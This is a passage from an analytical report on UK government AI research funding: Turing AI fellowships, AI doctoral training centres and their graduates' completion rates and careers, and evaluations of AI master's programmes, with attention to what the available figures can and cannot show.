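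The fellows also get time on the government's AI supercomputers. UKRI reserved up to 5 million GPU hours for them until at least March 2030, or 1 million each if there were five. A GPU hour is one hour on one GPU, the type of chip researchers use to train most AI models. One million hours would keep about 36 chips running day and night for the 38 months from February 2027, the latest start date.

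On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced three Global Fellows, out of a maximum of five. The reason for the shortfall is unclear. UKRI had not committed to a minimum number, and the funding was subject to final budget approval, so it could have lacked either money or suitable candidates.

### Experts from other fields

The other seventeen fellows announced that day hold Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships, which reverse one of the scheme's earlier rules by excluding people with a background in core AI research. They are for established researchers in other subjects who want to use AI on a problem of their own. The awards follow a recommendation in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and all seven research councils funded the call. UKRI particularly wanted bids in engineering biology, frontier physics, materials science, medical research and quantum technology, but accepted them from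 any field, including the humanities.

Each fellow has to work with an AI specialist, who helps plan the research and supports the fellow's training but does not lead the project. By the end of the fellowship, fellows should be able to lead a team that uses AI well and encourage others in their field to do the same, but UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)* does not require them to become leading AI experts.

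Roisin Buckley at Glasgow, for example, will develop AI tools that give engineers better information about conditions underground and on the seabed. Poor information about the ground delays projects such as offshore wind farms and raises their costs, according to Glasgow City of Science & Innovation's *University Of Glasgow Researcher Awarded Prestigious UKRI AI Fellowship* (2026). Neil Cummins at the London School of Economics (LSE) plans to use AI to transcribe 1.2 million handwritten wills held by the National Archives, according to LSE. Historians could then use the wills, which are too numerous for anyone to read, to study how people lived and worked over several centuries.

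UKRI put the cost of all twenty new fellowships at more than £39 million. The three Global Fellows could receive up to £4.5 million each, or £13.5 million in total, which leaves at least £25.5 million for the seventeen Pioneers, an average of at least £1.5 million each. UKRI had planned up to twelve Pioneer awards from a fund of £22 million (*Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships*, 2025). It therefore made at least five more Pioneer awards than planned and spent more on them, while the Global scheme shrank. UKRI may have moved money from the Global scheme to the Pioneers, but these figures do not prove it.

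Pioneer awards of £1.5 million over three years come to about £500,000 a year, nearly twice the yearly rate of the Acceleration Fellowships before adjusting for inflation. Each Pioneer may also get less computing time than planned. UKRI offered the group 6 million GPU hours, or 500,000 for each of twelve fellows, in *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*. Divided among seventeen fellows, the same total is about 350,000 each.

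The government created the fellowships because it feared losing AI researchers to other countries. The Global awards still serve that purpose, while the Pioneer awards aim to increase the use of AI in the rest of science and scholarship. That may well be the better investment now that AI tools are so capable, but it does little for the shortage of AI specialists that the 2017 review described.

### The Alan Turing Institute's smaller part

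The institute chose the fellows in 2019, but EPSRC has run the competitions since then. In the World-Leading rounds, the institute would not write letters of support or act as a partner in a bid, because it intended to work with whoever won. Its main job now is to bring the fellows together. The Global and Pioneer Fellows must take part in events such as coffee mornings and annual meetings. They can use the institute's offices but do not have to do their research there.

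UKRI made even this role "subject to renewal", when the institute was under heavy criticism and some people wanted to close it. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (30 November 2026) reports that, after UKRI called for significant change that year, a midterm review found "positive progress" towards better value for taxpayers. Both reviews assessed the institute, so they don't show whether the fellowships are good value. If the institute closed, the fellows would lose a meeting place and a programme of events, but their grants come from EPSRC.

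## What have the centres and fellowships produced?

In December 2023 a member of the House of Lords asked the government how many of its 1,000 new PhD places in AI it had created. Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the science department that the sixteen centres accounted for "1,000 PhDs that had already been created" and that the last cohort had started. The 1,000 were places for students, and hardly anyone had finished a doctorate by then. Bath's first students submitted their theses during the 2023–24 academic year, according to ART-AI, and the earliest doctorate listed for Edinburgh's biomedical centre dates from August 2024.

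UKRI does not seem to have published a total for doctorates since then. The centres' own web pages give a partial count.

### Students and doctorates at three centres

The University of Edinburgh recruited 58 students to its biomedical AI centre. Its *2019 Cohort*, *2020 Cohort* and *2021 Cohort* list 19 graduates between them, the latest from March 2026. At Bath, ART-AI's *Our Students* lists 61 people from the five UKRI-funded intakes, one more than the 60 the university had promised. ART-AI had eight graduates by spring 2025 and had announced eleven more by the middle of 2026.

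| Year of entry | Edinburgh doctorates | Bath doctorates | Bath students listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2020 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2021 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Eight out of ten is a good result for Bath's first cohort, although it took almost seven years. Half of the second cohort had no announced doctorate by mid-2026, nearly two years after their four-year programme was due to end. Some of these students may have taken leave or be waiting for an examination. The third cohort was not due to finish until autumn 2025, which mostly explains its low number.

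These rates may also be too high, because Bath's list leaves out some people who started. ART-AI reported in its 2020–21 review that 18 students had joined that September, but the list now has 16 for that year. The missing two may have withdrawn, moved to another programme, or chosen not to be listed.

At Edinburgh, the students who started in 2019 typically received their doctorates in spring 2025, more than five and a half years later. The few who started in 2021 and have already graduated took about four to four and a half years. The slower students from 2021 have not finished yet, so these figures do not show that the centre has got faster.

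Bristol's numbers look smaller, with ten students listed on its pages for 2020, ten for 2021 and seven for 2022. To reach its target of at least 50 over five years, the university would have needed 23 more from the 2019 and 2023 intakes, or fewer if these lists also omit people who left. Nobody can calculate the scheme's final completion rate until Bristol's last students finish in 2027.

None of the three centres' pages gives a number for withdrawals. WISE CDT, an older centre outside the AI scheme, does publish one. Its *Completion Rates* reports that by December 2024 the centre had produced 58 PhDs and one MPhil, a lower research degree. Six students were still writing up and 19 had withdrawn, all but one voluntarily. If those groups cover everyone who started, 69% had a PhD and 23% had left. At the same rate, 1,000 AI students would produce about 700 doctorates. This is only an illustration,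 because WISE is one centre in another subject and the pandemic delayed or ended several of its students' work.

### Where the graduates went

The University of Edinburgh has published more than most about its graduates' jobs. According to its *Alumni Destinations*, 42% of the biomedical centre's alumni were in industry in autumn 2025, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare.

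The university gives no headcount, but the smallest group that would produce those percentages is 19 people, with eight in industry, eight in academia, two in research organisations and one in healthcare. Only 14 people had received their doctorates by the middle of that October, so the chart probably includes some who had started work while waiting for theirs. Bryan Li, for instance, began a fellowship at Imperial in September 2025 and was not yet on the lists of graduates.

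With only 19 people in the count, one person changing jobs can shift a percentage by about five points. For example, Filippo Corponi finished a doctorate on monitoring mood disorders with wearable devices, went back to work as a consultant psychiatrist for the National Health Service (NHS), and then joined a research fellowship at Imperial in October 2025. Depending on the date of the count, Corponi could be the only person in the healthcare category or one of several in the academic category.

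Individual careers are more informative than the chart. The University of Edinburgh's *Alumni* lists several graduates whose jobs follow closely from their research. Rohan Gorantla built models to predict how strongly a possible drug binds to a protein, and now works on early drug discovery at Novartis. Michael Stam developed ways to evaluate newly designed proteins, and leads AI work at a start-up trying to combat antimicrobial resistance. Twenty students, about a third of those recruited, did internships or placements at organisations including AstraZeneca, Microsoft and Anthropic, and some of them got jobs that way. Edinburgh seems to have had more success with placements than the centres' complaints in 2022 would suggest.

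The chart is less useful for judging whether the training added to Britain's supply of researchers, because it does not separate jobs in Britain from jobs abroad. Barry Ryan, who started in 2021, is now a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL in Switzerland, according to the University of Edinburgh. A job like his counts as academia in the chart, just as one at a Scottish university would.

Bath's graduates also work in different sectors. In the centre's annual report for 2024–25, the director wrote that they had "successful careers in both industry and academia" (ART-AI). A few months later, ART-AI (2025) profiled three of them. Mafalda Ribeiro was designing models for biology at the AI company InstaDeep. Elsa Zhong had returned to China as an assistant professor. Tory Frame had worked on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and then become a senior director at the Competition and Markets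 Authority, where Frame's teams follow the latest developments in AI. The post is very senior for someone with a new PhD, so Frame's earlier experience probably counted for a lot.

The centre chose to celebrate these people, and Edinburgh's chart appears on the website of its successor centre, which is seeking applicants. Neither university therefore had much reason to feature unemployed graduates.

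The centres also differ in subject: biomedical graduates can go to drug companies and hospitals, while graduates in speech technology or music face other employers and salaries. Edinburgh and Bath, included here because they publish names, together recruited about 120 of the planned 1,000 students. Centres with worse results may well publish less, so figures from two or three centres cannot represent all sixteen.

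### What UKRI credits to its fellows

When UKRI announced the last three World-Leading Fellows in 2024, it described the achievements of four earlier ones, two of whom had set up new institutions. Mirella Lapata founded the Generative AI Laboratory at Edinburgh, which is meant to ensure that generative AI benefits society and the economy. Samuel Kaski established the Centre for AI Fundamentals at Manchester and the city's unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

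New laboratories and centres fit the purpose of the larger awards, and a laboratory can continue after the fellowship ends. But a new centre needs premises, staff and usually other grants, so it is hard to say how much of either the fellowship paid for, or whether the university would have created it anyway.

The other two examples are public work. Michael Wooldridge explained AI to a general audience in the Royal Institution's 2023 Christmas Lectures. Philip Torr contributed to a United Nations consultation on *Governing AI for Humanity*, an interim report that called for closer links between international norms and how AI is developed and introduced. Giving the lectures is an achievement in itself, but the value of Torr's contribution depends on whether it changed anything, and UKRI did not claim that it had changed the UN's conclusions.

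None of the four examples is a research finding, although a fellow's main duty is research that advances AI. Press releases may leave findings out because a lecture series is much easier to describe than a new theorem. Judging the research would require collecting the publications that acknowledge each award and comparing them with what the same people produced before it.

### Did the money keep people in Britain?

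Yulan He moved from Warwick to King's College London, and Ivan Tyukin moved there from Leicester, according to the update notes on the UK government's page about the fellowships. Christopher Yau, who won a fellowship at Manchester, now also helps to run a doctoral centre in the fundamentals of AI at the Ellison Institute of Technology. In *The fundamentals of artificial intelligence and education in 2026* (2025), a post on Yau's website, Yau writes as a "UK-based academic scientist".

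All three appear to have stayed in Britain. The scheme may have helped to keep them, or it may have made no difference because they never meant to leave. The move from Leicester to King's College London shows that a researcher is in demand and willing to change jobs, but not that they would otherwise have gone abroad. Leicester lost a fellow and King's gained one, so the move made no net difference to Britain.

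If 27 of the 30 original fellows are still working in Britain five years from now, the scheme's effect on retention will depend on how many of them would have stayed without the money. Nobody has published that number. The scheme would have kept three people, at about £23 million each, if 24 would have stayed anyway, or twelve, at under £6 million each, if only 15 would have. The money also bought research, so the cost per fellow kept would not measure the scheme's full value.

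It is also unclear what should count as leaving. The rules allow a fellow to spend half the week at a technology firm in London, which takes them out of the university part-time but keeps them in the country. Someone who worked on AI safety in government for a while would leave academic research, but that might be what ministers wanted. An evaluator would need to record the employer, the country and the share of time separately. The best time to do this would be a few years after the funding ended, because a five-year research award gives its holder a good reason to stay until it runs out.

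### What an evaluation would need

The obvious comparison group for the fellows is applicants who narrowly missed an award. They had similar records, and UKRI already knows who they are. If many of them moved abroad while the fellows stayed, that would be decent evidence that the fellowships worked. Comparing the fellows with all unsuccessful applicants would be less fair, since the panels were trying to pick the strongest candidates. There are 30 fellows spread over five rounds, so one or two departures could change the result.

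The doctoral centres would be easier to study because they are larger. ART-AI had over 250 applications for the 18 places it filled in 2021. Some applicants it turned down will have taken a PhD in AI elsewhere, perhaps at another of the sixteen centres, and others will have gone straight into a job. If most of them became AI researchers anyway, the centres added fewer people to the field than their intake suggests. An evaluator would also want to compare the centres' students with AI students on ordinary studentships, to see whether training in a cohort is worth the extra effort.

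UKRI collects some of the necessary information. According to its *Annual Monitoring Survey for 2018 CDTs*, the standard student records leave out part of what UKRI needs to evaluate its training grants, so it asks for more each year. It is unclear whether this survey covers the sixteen AI centres. UKRI has a separate form for the AI centres funded in 2023, with 25 questions about recruitment, ten about training and three about impacts. That balance is reasonable for centres that have just opened, but it will need to change once their students start to graduate.

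Searches found no published evaluation of the sixteen AI centres. It is less certain whether anyone has evaluated the fellowships. EPSRC did review an earlier generation of 115 doctoral centres halfway through their funding, and published the results in 2017. *UK research council 'misleading' on quality of doctoral training* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reported that EPSRC was accused of misleading universities about the centres' performance after it emerged that fewer than half had been rated "good".

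### The master's courses

The government has published evaluations of two cheaper programmes that came out of the same policy. One is the scheme for companies to fund master's places. In *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme*, Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues (2022) found that 19 companies funded 125 scholarships and placements over three years. The target in the business case was 200 in the first year alone. The Institute of Coding, which ran the scheme, had been in touch with 442 companies, so about one in 23 took part. Firms were reluctant because the students they sponsored might go on to work elsewhere, and the pandemic made them more cautious.

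Companies contributed about £1.3 million, compared with the £5 million forecast in the business case, while the government spent £394,000. The evaluation presents this as a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3. This ratio is generous because it counts every pound from a company as a benefit of the scheme, although Campbell-Jack and colleagues accept that some of the scholarships might have existed without it. They also could not verify the £1.3 million, because the money went directly from companies to universities. The same doubts apply to the £78 million that partners pledged to the doctoral centres.

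The evaluators interviewed only about 23 people and did not study what happened to the students, partly because the Institute of Coding had not been required to collect data on them. Even so, they established that the scheme fell well short of its original aims, and they found some of the reasons.

The second programme, which has a stronger evaluation, pays universities in England to run conversion courses, master's degrees in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects. *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), the third interim report by the careers research organisation CRAC, records at least 16,314 enrolments since 2019, against a target of 10,900. Universities had awarded 2,530 scholarships, close to their target of 2,635.

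The 2023–24 figures show why evaluators should check what universities report. Universities first told the regulator that 5,350 students had enrolled that year, but official student records later showed 4,250. The evaluators left out three universities with poor data, which explains part of the gap.

CRAC also had a comparison group, a sample of similar master's courses outside the programme. Women made up 41% of students on the funded courses and 33% on the others. Among students from the UK, 25% were Black, compared with 14%. The scholarships gave priority to these groups and account for most of the difference:

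| 2023–24 entrants | Scholarship holders | Others on funded courses | Comparison courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 36% | 33% |
| Students with a declared disability | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Black students, as a share of those from the UK | 37% | 15% | 14% |

Students without scholarships on the funded courses were about as diverse as students elsewhere. The courses will probably continue, but they may lose their gains in diversity, because government money for the scholarships ended in 2024–25 and most universities expect to offer very few in future.

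There is less evidence on jobs. Over half of the British graduates who answered CRAC's survey had a new job, a job offer or a doctoral place, and about a third were still looking. Most of the new jobs were in AI or data science in the UK. CRAC reported no equivalent figures for graduates of the comparison courses, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the programme improved anyone's chances of finding work.
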